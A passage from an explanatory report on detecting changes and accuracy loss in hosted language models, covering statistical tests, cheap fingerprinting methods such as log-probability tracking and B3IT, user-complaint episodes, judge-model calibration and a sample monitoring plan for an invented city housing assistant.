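When a rented model seems to have got worse, an operator has to find out whether the model has changed and whether its answers are less accurate. A few cheap requests can often show that a model has changed. Measuring a loss of accuracy takes hundreds or thousands of questions with known answers, because even an unchanged model's scores vary.

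### How many questions does a test need?

Operators usually compare versions by rerunning a test set, a fixed collection of questions with agreed standards for a good answer. Someone has to keep the test set current, because if a city changes its rent cap and the test set still has the old figure, a correct answer will count as an error.

A test score is only an estimate of a model's quality. Suppose a model answers 80% of users' questions correctly. On a random sample of 100 questions, the standard error of its score is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 100, or 4 percentage points, so any score from 72% to 88%, which is within two standard errors, would be unsurprising.

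Now suppose that an update lowers accuracy from 80% to 77%. The operator wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If each version answers its own random sample, the number of questions per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the fall, detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many questions.

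Much of this noise arises because one sample may happen to contain harder questions than the other. Giving both versions the same questions removes that difference, and then only the answers that changed matter. Suppose that 7% of answers go from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, which is the same fall of 3 points. The number of shared questions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.07 + 0.04) / 0.03² ≈ 960

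The two versions together now produce about 1,900 answers instead of 5,800. An operator that saved the old version's answers needs only 960 new ones.

This calculation follows from the analysis by Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, which adapts a test that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. McNemar's test ignores every question on which the two versions are both right or both wrong. If the versions are equally good, each remaining question is like a coin toss, as likely to favour one version as the other. With b questions going from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the test calculates

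(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In the example, b is 67 and c is 38, which gives 8.0. Kübler and colleagues prefer an exact version that looks only for a decline. It asks how often 105 coin tosses would give at least 67 heads, and the answer is about 0.3% of the time. An analyst who compared the two overall scores as if they came from separate samples would get 5.4% and might dismiss the fall as chance.

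Many operators have far fewer than 960 questions. With 200 questions and the same rates of change, 14 answers would get worse and 8 would get better, and chance alone would produce a result at least that bad 14% of the time. A test set of that size can reliably detect only falls of about 6 or 7 points or more. Staff can still read the 14 answers that got worse. If one now misstates the rent cap, it needs fixing regardless of the average score.

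### Answers that change when the model has not

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon ran Llama 3.1 8B twice on 25,282 questions with identical settings, and 1.3% of the answers switched between right and wrong. When they moved the model to different hardware or serving software, 2.4–2.8% of the answers switched. The temperature was zero, which in theory makes a model give the same reply every time. In practice, tiny rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing, and they can change which word the model picks.

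Overall accuracy moved by no more than 0.14 points in these reruns, so switched answers alone don't indicate harm. Of two versions of the model that stored some of their numbers less precisely, one switched 8.7% of answers and lost no accuracy, while the other switched 9.0% and lost 0.79 points, a fall that chance would produce about twice in 100,000 tries. Models that reason at length vary more. Kübler and colleagues cite work by Yuan and colleagues in which accuracy differed by up to 9% between setups that should have been equivalent.

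The paper also says its method can confidently detect a fall of 0.3%, but the evidence for this is weaker. The test questions came from several benchmarks, and the researchers combined the results in three ways: by pooling all the questions, by looking for the benchmark with the largest fall, and by combining the p-values from each benchmark. For the 0.3% fall, these methods gave p-values of 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6%. The paper counts a decline as real if any of the three is below 5%, which could raise the risk of a false alarm to as much as 15%.

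Looking for the largest fall is still useful when a product may fail on a single topic. If only rent-cap answers get worse and they make up a tenth of the test set, an operator could easily miss the decline in the pooled result.

Kübler and colleagues also shortened repeated tests by dropping questions whose results didn't vary. They ran the original model ten times on 12,032 questions with a little randomness, and 5,604 gave the same result every time. The remaining questions still contained 86–89% of the answers that switched when they compressed the model. The shortened set no longer estimates accuracy for ordinary users, and it would be sensible to run the full set occasionally in case a serious fault affects dropped questions that the model had always answered correctly.

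### Comparing samples of answers

To learn whether a hosted model has changed at all, an outsider needs no correct answers. But replies vary between requests, so one different reply means little. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect many replies to the same prompts from two sources, or from one source at two times, and compare the collections. For each pair of replies, they count the positions at which both have the same token, which is a word or piece of a word. They then calculate

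distance = average similarity within the old replies + average similarity within the new replies − 2 × average similarity between old and new replies

Software next mixes all the replies and repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, recalculating the distance each time. If the random splits rarely give a distance as large as the original, the model has probably changed.

With small samples, counting the positions at which two replies match worked better than more elaborate measures, even though it is crude. "The cap applies to this flat" and "The cap also applies to this flat" match only in their first two words, because the extra word shifts the rest. Using ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the measure had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that somebody had compressed a model or added a hidden statistical signature to its text. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 hosted versions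 of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released, some by more than a completely different model would have.

A closed model's weights are not published, so outsiders cannot use them as a reference for testing the service. An operator that saved some of the service's replies before a change can compare the current replies with those instead.

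*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) is less positive about this test. When it applied the test to compressed versions of smaller models, the chance of detection stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which is no better than the rate of false alarms. The test also found large distances between copies of the same model running on different serving software. This is a false alarm for someone who suspects that a provider has swapped the model, but a useful warning for an operator that wants to know whether its product's answers may differ.

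### Tracking log probabilities

Some services will return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which carry far more information than the chosen token alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", request one token and record these values. The values fluctuate, so the researchers average them over several requests and test whether the averages have changed. The method could detect a single step of further training.

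Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 at the researchers' prices for GPT-4.1, versus $146 for comparing samples of replies and $332 for rerunning 100 algebra questions.

The team monitored 189 hosted models from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to openly available models. It asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two said they could not share details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly. The team found no changes to the 19 models that OpenAI itself served, which is reassuring for operators that pin a version there, but it did find a change to GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service. Its threshold for reporting a change was high, so it may have missed smaller ones.

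The main limitation is that only 23% of the hosted models the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

### B3IT, step by step

B3IT, short for Black-Box Border Input Tracking, needs only the tokens themselves. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe how it works:

1. Send a large number of very short prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature the service allows. Keep those that produce more than one different first token. For these prompts, the model's two top choices are nearly tied.
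2. Send each of five such prompts 50 times and record how often each token appears.
3. At regular intervals, send each prompt three more times and compare the new tokens with the record.
4. If the mix of tokens shifts and stays shifted, conclude that the model has changed.

Near-ties make small changes visible because of how temperature works. A model gives each possible token a score, and if only tokens A and B are in contention, the chance of A is

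p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B) / T))

where T is the temperature. Dividing by a very small T greatly enlarges any gap between the scores. Suppose that A and B start level and that an update nudges A slightly ahead:

| A's lead after the update | Chance of A at temperature 1 | Chance of A at temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 50.5% | 88% |
| 0.05 | 51% | 99% |

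Noticing the shift would take thousands of replies at the ordinary temperature of 1, but a handful may be enough at 0.01. This only works if the prompt produces a near-tie. If A leads by 2 and the update cuts its lead to 1.95, the model will still choose A practically every time at low temperature.

Exact ties between scores should almost never occur, but near-ties are common because servers round numbers and their calculations fluctuate slightly. In most of the services the researchers tested, finding a near-tie took fewer than 1,500 requests.

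Using several prompts makes a misleading result less likely. If a prompt's two tokens are still evenly tied, the model will return the same token three times in a row in a quarter of checks. If all five prompts are still tied, this will happen on every one of them in only about one in 1,000 checks.

The researchers tested B3IT on nine small open models that they had altered by known amounts. It scored 0.90 at telling changed models from unchanged ones, where guessing would score 0.5, and hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best other method that relies only on replies scored 0.88 and would cost $67, about 30 times as much. The same team created both B3IT and the test, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

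### What B3IT found in live services

The team also used B3IT to check 53 commercially hosted models daily for 23 days. Eight showed changes that lasted at least four days. One of these changes matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which on January 29, 2026 had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a model twice the size. Two more, at other companies, resembled another redirection that Together AI had announced. The causes of the remaining five are unknown. Most of the services were inexpensive, so the rate of change may not apply to the leading closed models.

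B3IT cannot work when a service hides the first token the model produces, as happened with two models on Amazon's Bedrock. It would also lose most of its sensitivity on newer Claude models, which accept only the default temperature. After a change, the old near-ties may have disappeared, so the search for near-ties may have to start again.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, avoid that search by sending the same fixed prompts to every model. Each check takes 800 short requests, compared with B3IT's 15. In trials on models they ran themselves, the first check after a change detected every kind except a small drop in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 checks. On live services, one provider confirmed a change that the system had flagged. The provider had moved the model to another hardware supplier after a machine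 failed, and there is no evidence that the answers got worse.

None of these methods shows whether a change did harm, and they can miss a fault that affects few requests. When Anthropic's servers misrouted 0.8% of requests in August 2025, a set of 15 requests would have had only an 11% chance of including a misrouted one. Chauvin and colleagues recommend using log probability tracking as a frequent, cheap check and running fuller tests when it detects a change. The operator would then rerun its test set on the day the model changed instead of waiting for the next scheduled test.

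### Daily public tests

Several groups run trackers that test popular models every day and publish the scores. They can detect a decline that a one-off test at launch would miss, but small samples and frequent checks both make false alarms likely. If a tracker tests one unchanged model daily and reports every result that is significant at the 5% level, it has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. Leshin and colleagues deal with this by accumulating evidence over successive checks and declaring a change only when the total passes a threshold.

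MarginLab runs 50 programming tasks a day through Claude Code to detect statistically significant declines, according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*. If Claude Code solves about half of the tasks on average, a day's score has to differ from that average by about 14 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. With a week's 350 tasks, the threshold falls to about 5 points. A tracker of this size could not reliably have detected the effect of the length limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code in April 2026, which lasted four days and lowered the score on one internal test by 3%. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* describes another site, which runs seven coding tasks every four hours and attempts each one seven times. Repeating a task reduces the noise from varying replies, but seven tasks cover very little of what programmers do.

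Cost limits what such projects can do. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of about 100 everyday tasks, such as naming a bird from a photograph, decoding a word or counting the clothes in a wardrobe. Running it on models from seven companies costs about $50 a day. In a trial, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell between July 26 and July 27, 2026. On July 29, OpenAI announced that it had changed the model to refine its performance, and the paper suggests that such changes may have caused the fall.

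The timing of the dip is weak evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol had just reached its highest score of the trial, almost 75%, and scores tend to drop after an unusually good day. Every model's score fluctuated during the nine days. Command A+, which is made by Cohere rather than OpenAI, beat two models on July 26 and fell behind both the next day. OpenAI also changes its models often. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced another update on August 6, so a dip on almost any date that fortnight would have been close to an announcement.

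A small test's score can also move noticeably when the model hasn't changed. If 10 of 100 answers switch between two runs of an unchanged model, each equally likely to get better or worse, the score will move by at least 4 points about a third of the time. GardenBench is even less informative than its 100 tasks suggest, because models averaged under 15% on the bookshelf and wardrobe tasks, and a task that nearly every model always fails can hardly reveal a decline. A longer run in late August showed no steady rise or fall in any model.

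The researchers could have tested whether OpenAI's changes were a cause by running the full set several times on each day and applying McNemar's test to the answers. Detecting a change on July 27 with B3IT or a similar method would have provided even better evidence.

### How often are users right that a model got worse?

Users often complain of a decline before a company's own tests show one. In five episodes between August 2025 and May 2026, the company investigated or responded publicly:

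| Complaints about | When | What the company reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | A routing failure had made it perform worse |
| Claude models | August–September 2025 | Three faults in the serving software |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | October 2025 | Several smaller problems, but no large one |
| Claude Code | March–April 2026 | Three harmful changes to the product |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | A problem that OpenAI fixed within two days |

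Four of the five companies' accounts confirmed a decline, one was inconclusive, and none showed that users had imagined it. These figures don't indicate how often complaints are right in general, because companies investigate when complaints are numerous and seldom publish a report when a complaint leads nowhere. It is also harder to rule out a decline than to confirm one, since a single fault is enough to confirm it, while engineers who find no fault may have looked in the wrong place.

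The GPT-5 case was the quickest to resolve. Digital Money Box's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Launch Sparks Revolt* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged within days that the model had "seemed way dumber" than intended. Many other complaints at the launch were about GPT-5's colder tone, which is a matter of taste.

The Codex case shows why an inconclusive investigation should not count as a refutation. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) attributed the complaints to smaller faults and to changes in behaviour over time, some of them encouraged by new features. But in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the developer johnzfitch describes a bug that shipped on October 1, 2025, and remained after the investigation until johnzfitch reported it in January 2026. It is unknown how many of the original complaints this bug explains.

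In May 2026, OpenAI's Codex team said it was looking into reports about GPT-5.5 but had found nothing conclusive, and that its systems were healthy. Altman (2026) said such investigations sometimes find only that users have become used to the model and want more, but in this case there was a fault. Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status page, shows that OpenAI applied a fix less than nine hours after opening the incident. aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reports that the head of Codex acknowledged the model had performed worse for some users.

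Altman's explanation may still account for other complaints, and so may chance. Suppose that a model fails one task in ten and that each user gives it 20 tasks a day. On any given day, about 43 of every 1,000 users will see five or more failures, enough to make them think that something has changed. One poster in the forum thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded* felt the model get worse, improve and get worse again in about ten days. That pattern could come from a real fault, an overloaded service or a run of harder tasks, and the poster had no way to tell which.

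Users are better at noticing a decline than at explaining it. Willison (2026), an independent commentator, concluded that the complaints about Claude Code were "grounded in real problems" but that the models were not the cause. Anthropic says that its API, which other companies' products use to reach its models, was unaffected. Tests such as GardenBench and B3IT, which send prompts straight to the API, would therefore have found nothing wrong. An operator should run at least some of its tests through the finished product, as MarginLab does with Claude Code.

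Anthropic says users made it possible to find the faults by sending specific, reproducible examples. An operator that receives such an example can run the prompt 20 times on the current version and 20 times on the previous one, if the provider still serves it, and compare the number of failures.

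## What should be monitored in live use when correct answers are unknown?

Live questions, unlike those in a test set, don't come with agreed answers. When the invented housing-benefit assistant tells a tenant that the rent cap does not apply, the city's software stores the reply but not whether it was right. The tenant may overpay for a year and never find out. Dolin and colleagues, quoted by Rao and colleagues, write that correct answers for live data are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Operators therefore watch signals that tend to change when quality changes, and pay people to check a sample of replies.

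### Six kinds of monitoring

Rao and colleagues divide the field into six categories. The examples in the last column apply them to the city's assistant.

| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Do answers match the current rules? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | How often do searches of the index fail? |
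| Human factors | Is the system transparent and of high quality for people? | Do tenants understand the answers? |
| Security | Is it safe from attacks and misuse? | How many prompt injections get through? |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Do staff delete old conversations on time? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do more eligible tenants claim benefit? |

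The categories come from three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The workshops drew 33 people from US federal agencies, 26 invited outside experts and 157 people at a larger meeting. The report gives a total of over 250, but these figures add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks and excerpts from the papers by theme. Human factors took up a larger share of the remarks than of the literature, and security took up a smaller share, so researchers may be neglecting problems that practitioners meet when people use a product.

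Participants said they lacked reliable reference answers, agreed baselines and thresholds for action. They also described logs scattered across systems, expensive monitoring and difficulty hiring qualified staff. One participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The report collects expert opinion and doesn't measure how common each obstacle is or recommend thresholds.

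### Errors, refusals and changes in the questions

The easiest signals to collect are already in the product's logs. Error messages, empty replies and timeouts can alert staff within minutes to a retired model or a broken search. Refusals are harder to interpret, because a rise may mean that a safety filter has become too strict or that tenants are asking about something the guidance doesn't cover. A fall can also be a problem if the model has started to answer questions it used to decline. These counts don't detect well-written wrong answers, which are the typical failure when documents are out of date.

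Operators can also measure how far the mix of questions has moved. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes the most widely used measure in credit scoring, the population stability index:

index = sum over topics of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose that the city's software sorts questions into three topics and that their shares change between two months:

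| Topic | Old share | New share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit claims | 50% | 35% | 0.0535 |
| Repairs | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Rents, including the rent cap | 20% | 35% | 0.0839 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.1374 |

The usual rule of thumb is that an index below 0.1 means no substantial change and an index of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. The review calls anything in between a small change, though practitioners often call it moderate. An index of 0.14 would therefore trigger a mild alarm.

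The alarm shows that tenants are asking about different things. That alone needn't lower accuracy, as the earlier rent-cap example showed. If the city had changed the rent cap while the mix of questions stayed the same, the index would be zero even though every answer about the cap could be wrong. The index is also 0.14 when the shares move back from 35/30/35 to 50/30/20, so a return to normal sets off the same alarm. The sensible response is to have a caseworker check a few dozen recent answers about rents against the current rules.

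The rule of thumb also doesn't account for the number of questions. With 30 new questions and a very large baseline, chance alone would push the index above 0.1 about 22% of the time. With 1,000 new questions, even an index of 0.006 would be statistically significant at the 5% level. According to the review, Yurdakul and Naranjo prefer thresholds that adjust for sample size. The index also becomes infinite if a topic appears in only one of the two periods, as a new benefit scheme would, so the city needs a separate alert for new topics.

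### What users do and don't report

Users rarely rate replies. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant, Cider Chat, for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of 36,000 replies (0.6%), in 2% of conversations. Sentiment analysis of users' later messages covered about 67% of conversations, because it only requires the user to write again. But strong sentiment was rare, and only about 0.2% of turns were extremely negative.

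The people who rate answers aren't typical either. One of Rao and colleagues' participants warned that pop-up surveys mostly get responses from unhappy people. If 10% of users were unhappy and 6% of them left a rating, compared with 1.5% of the others, unhappy users would account for 31% of the ratings. The trend could still be useful if rating habits stayed the same, but they vary with the task. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chatbot in live use, found that the ratio of positive to negative ratings differed between uses such as romantic role-play and making images. A shift in what people use the product for can therefore change the average rating even if quality stays the same. Users also often skipped the thumbs-up button after a clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer, which makes asking for clarification look worse than it is.

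Operators learn more from written complaints, but users find them hard to write. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), a participant said that "explaining why [a response is wrong] is hard". Other complaints never reach the operator. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analysed Reddit discussions of seven chatbots and found that users there most often reported problems with validity and reliability.

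Users' behaviour provides more data than their ratings. *UXBench* (2026) found very few explicit ratings in a sample of 400,000 turns, so it also counted complaints, repeated or rephrased questions, and follow-ups sent too quickly for the user to have read the reply. A rephrased question may mean that the answer was useless or that the user has thought of a better question. One message can also contain both praise and criticism. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), a user wrote "Good answer" and in the same sentence asked the model to continue from step 17, where it had presumably stopped.

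Hand-overs to staff are the most informative of these signals if the caseworker who takes over records whether the assistant's answer was right. The hand-over rate alone is ambiguous, because it can rise when answers get worse or when the city makes the button for reaching a person easier to find, and it can fall when tenants give up. Even good records cover only conversations that reach a caseworker, and a tenant who believes a wrong answer doesn't ask for a person, rephrase the question or leave a rating.

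### When the answers look steady but are wrong

Some monitoring tools score the answers themselves, for example by asking the model the same question several times and checking whether the replies agree. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether such scores warn of errors. In the longer of Şenol's two experiments, each conversation had 100 turns. Every message updated a running record, such as a warehouse's stock, and asked a question with an exact answer. Accuracy collapsed within about 20 turns, even when the questions got no harder. The figures for GPT-4o-mini show how little the other scores revealed:

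| Score | What it measures | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of answers that are correct | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Stability | Similarity of the reasoning in repeated replies | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Consistency | Agreement between the final answers in repeated replies | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | Lack of contradiction between steps | 0.54 | 0.47 |

Stability rose, while consistency and coherence fell far less than accuracy. Consistency rose for a while as accuracy halved. Şenol suggests that a model that has adopted a wrong figure can reason from it coherently and repeatably. Over turns 21 to 100, the model's accuracy was 0.65 when it received a verified summary of the current record and 0.09 when it received the full conversation. The city could apply this by keeping a tenant's rent and income in a form and sending the current values with each question.

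The models in this study are small or old by current standards, the tasks are mostly arithmetic, and only GPT-4o-mini had complete data for the scores that need repeated replies. The decline happened within conversations rather than over months. But the result is still a good reason not to treat agreement between replies as a substitute for checking them.

Şenol also shows why operators should combine conversations. Even if a monitor knew which answers were right, a single check of the last 20 answers in one conversation could reliably detect a fall from 80% accuracy only if the drop was about 24 percentage points. With 18 conversations combined, it could reliably detect a drop of about 5 points.

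### Correcting a judge model with human grades

A judge model can grade every answer, but its mistakes distort the result. If a is the true accuracy, s the share of right answers that the judge passes and f the share of wrong answers that it passes, then

share passed = a × s + (1 − a) × f

Suppose the judge passes 95% of correct answers (s) and 40% of wrong ones (f). When the city changed its rent cap in the earlier example, accuracy fell from 92% to 82.8%. The judge's pass rate would fall only from 90.6% to 85.5%, so it would miss almost half of the decline. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's error rates from answers that both people and the judge have graded.

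A simpler correction, in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), subtracts the judge's average error on the human-graded sample:

corrected accuracy = judge's pass rate on all answers − (judge's pass rate on the sample − experts' pass rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge passes 91% of 5,000 answers. Experts grade a random 200 of them and pass 82%, while the judge passes 89% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate on this sample is 7 percentage points higher than the experts', so the corrected accuracy for all 5,000 answers is 91% minus 7 points, or 84%.

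The judge may reduce the margin of error only slightly. If it disagreed with the experts on 26 of the 200 answers, the corrected figure would have a margin of error of about 5.0 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for the experts' grades alone. If it disagreed on only 14, the fewest possible with these pass rates, the margin would be about 3.6 points. A city with a mediocre judge should therefore spend its money on more expert grading. With very small samples, the corrected figure can be worse than the human grades alone, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 graded answers for its software. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the experts' mistakes also carry over into the correction.

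Expert review of a random sample is the only signal here that estimates accuracy directly, but it can miss rare faults. If one answer in 1,000 could cause a tenant to lose their home, a sample of 200 has an 18% chance of including at least one such answer. Experts should also read conversations that look suspicious, such as those with complaints, but leave them out of the accuracy estimate because they aren't typical.

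### When the judge changes

A judge is a model that a provider can update. If its scores fall, the product may have got worse or the judge may have become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these causes with anchors, a set of answers that people have already graded. The current judge repeatedly rescores them alongside live answers. Because the anchors stay the same, only a change in the judge can shift their scores systematically.

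Li tested this by replacing one Gemini judge with another that was slightly more lenient. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five live answers, the method detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 live answers, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. When nothing had changed, Li's method raised a false alarm in 3% of runs on the first dataset, compared with 75% for a common alternative that repeats a standard significance test after every new score.

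Anchors can't show how well a judge grades new kinds of answers. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, tuned judges on online-shopping conversations that people had graded for bias, toxicity and personalisation, then abruptly changed the mix of high and low grades. In one test, a judge's average error on a five-point scale rose from 0.37 to 0.66, worse than an untuned judge's. Further tuning reduced it to 0.52. By the end, all twelve set-ups were better than an untuned judge, but most had not regained their earlier advantage. Conditions were also easier than in live use, because the judges received a human grade for every item immediately.

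Netflix has tried checking its judges against human graders every week. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe judges that check short texts explaining why Netflix recommends a title. Each week, at least three people grade each of about 300 texts, and the majority decides the correct grade. Staff then compare the judge and each rater with the majority. The judge passes if

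judge's score ≥ raters' average score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

If three raters score 89%, 92% and 95%, the average is 92%, the standard deviation is 3 points, and the judge must score at least 86%. A harder week lowers this minimum. But vague guidelines that make raters disagree would lower it too, and a standard deviation from three people is very imprecise. If the judge falls below the minimum, Netflix retunes its instructions and a person reviews the new version before release. The judge never fell below the minimum during the five-week live test, so the retuning procedure has not been tested in live use.

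In the weekly reading, raters still found problems that the agreement scores didn't show, such as comparisons between stand-up specials with similar labels but very different cultural settings. When such a problem recurs, Netflix revises the guidelines for both the raters and the judge.

### When the graders' standards change

People's standards also shift as they grade, which Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call criteria drift. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, they watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a tool that picks out well-known names from tweets. Some participants added criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and others reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. One gave some answers bad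 grades only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

Sessions lasted 75 minutes at most and didn't cover products in live use, so the study doesn't show how fast standards shift over months. Shankar and colleagues doubt that standards would settle with more time, because participants adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw. If a city's reviewers become stricter between January and June, the assistant will seem to get worse. Reviewers can test for this by regrading some of January's answers in June without seeing the old grades. If the rules themselves have changed, however, reviewers need to correct the old grades, including the anchors' grades.

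### Monitoring shared abilities

An organisation that uses one model for many tasks may review too few answers from each task to notice a problem. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes that hospitals monitor abilities such as summarising or translating across all the tasks that use them. In its hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from recorded visits and write discharge instructions. The model occasionally leaves something out in each task. The hospital discovers only from the combined data that this happens when the input is too long, and then fixes all three tasks with one change to how the software prepares the text.

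Combining results across tasks can make a real rise in errors much easier to distinguish from chance. Suppose staff review 150 outputs from each of three tasks and normally find omissions in 4%, or 6 outputs per task. If they find 10 in one task, the rise could easily be chance, which would produce at least that many about 8% of the time. If they find 10 in each of the three tasks, chance would produce a total of 30 or more only about 0.5% of the time.

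Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks to combining tasks: central monitoring gives departments less control, nobody has a complete list of abilities to monitor, and very high-risk uses will probably still need their own checks. A fault confined to one task can also disappear in the combined average. Participants in the workshops of Rao and colleagues stressed that useful measures often depend on the particular use, which is another reason to monitor tasks both together and separately. A city could check across all its assistants whether answers follow the retrieved text, while housing staff check whether the rent-cap answers are right. No trial has yet shown that combined monitoring finds more faults than monitoring each task.

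### Monitoring without exposing users

Tenants may tell the assistant about debts, illness or violence at home, so reading their conversations can itself do harm. Removing names doesn't always protect tenants, because times and other details can still identify them.

Anthropic's tool Clio summarises conversations in aggregate. As *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes it, one model extracts the main features of each conversation and leaves out personal details. Software then groups similar conversations and drops small groups, such as those with fewer than 50 conversations. Another model summarises each remaining group, and a third checks the summary for private information. These layers reduce the risk but don't guarantee privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* presents an attack that extracts private information from such summaries.

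*Urania* (2025) offers a formal guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much adding or removing one conversation can change the published summaries. The guarantee covers single conversations, so it is weaker for a user who has had many conversations.

Aggregate summaries can reveal that tenants have started asking about a new scheme, but they don't show whether the answers were right. They also leave out rare faults by design. If 20 tenants receive the same dangerous advice, a minimum group size of 50 may keep it out of the summary. So people still need to read a sample of individual conversations. The city can limit the privacy risk by removing names and addresses first, giving access to a few trained reviewers, and deleting the sample after grading.

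### A minimal monitoring plan

A small team could start with the plan below for the invented assistant. The thresholds are examples, and the team should adjust them once it knows how much each signal normally varies.

| Signal | Threshold | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, empty replies and refusals | Twice the normal daily rate | Engineer on duty | Check for recent changes and restore the previous version if needed |
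| Mix of topics | Index of 0.1 with at least 500 questions, or any new topic | Service manager | Have a caseworker check 30 answers on the topic that grew |
| Low ratings, complaints and repeated questions | A clear rise on one topic for two weeks | Service manager | Read the conversations and add confirmed errors to the test set |
| Hand-overs to staff | One answer that a caseworker marks as seriously wrong | Head of the casework team | Correct the source the same day and look for other tenants who got that answer |
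| Expert grades for 200 random answers a month | Below 88% correct | Housing policy lead | Find the topics responsible and switch them to human staff until fixed |
| Judge's scores on anchors, if the city uses a judge | A lasting shift from the first scores | Engineer | Stop using the judge's scores until people have recalibrated it |

The 88% threshold is about two standard errors below the assistant's launch accuracy of 92%. It would cause a false alarm about one month in 50 and detect the fall to 82.8% about 97% of the time. A month is too long to wait if the city knows that a rule is changing, so experts should also check answers on that topic the day the new rule takes effect.

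Each owner needs the authority to carry out the response. A participant in Rao and colleagues' study asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" If the housing policy lead can't switch off rent-cap answers without a committee meeting, the assistant will keep misleading tenants after the error is found.

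## How are a product's documents and models refreshed, and how often?

When monitoring reveals a wrong answer, someone has to work out which part of the product to change. A useful test is to paste the correct passage into the model's input by hand and ask the question again. If the answer is now right, the fault is probably in the documents or the search; if not, the prompt or the model needs work. The remedies below run roughly from least to most expensive.

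| Remedy | Fault it fixes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a document | A page is wrong or out of date | Old copies stay in the index |
| Rebuild the retrieval index | Searches return old, duplicate or poorly matched passages | Pages go missing during the rebuild |
| Change the prompt | Answers have the wrong format or ignore an unstated rule | Other answers get worse |
| Fine-tune the model | The model keeps failing at a narrow task despite clear instructions | The work does not carry over to the next model |
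| Edit single facts in the weights | The model misremembers a fact and has no document to consult | Damage builds up with each edit |
| Continue pretraining | The model lacks recent knowledge of a whole subject | It forgets older knowledge |
| Move to a newer model | Knowledge and abilities are out of date throughout | Prompts need repair and some right answers become wrong |

The last three rows apply differently to an operator that rents a closed model. The operator can't change the weights, and the provider has already paid to train the newer model, so switching mainly requires testing and repairing prompts. Operators often have to switch anyway before the provider retires the old model.

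### What outdated documents do to answers

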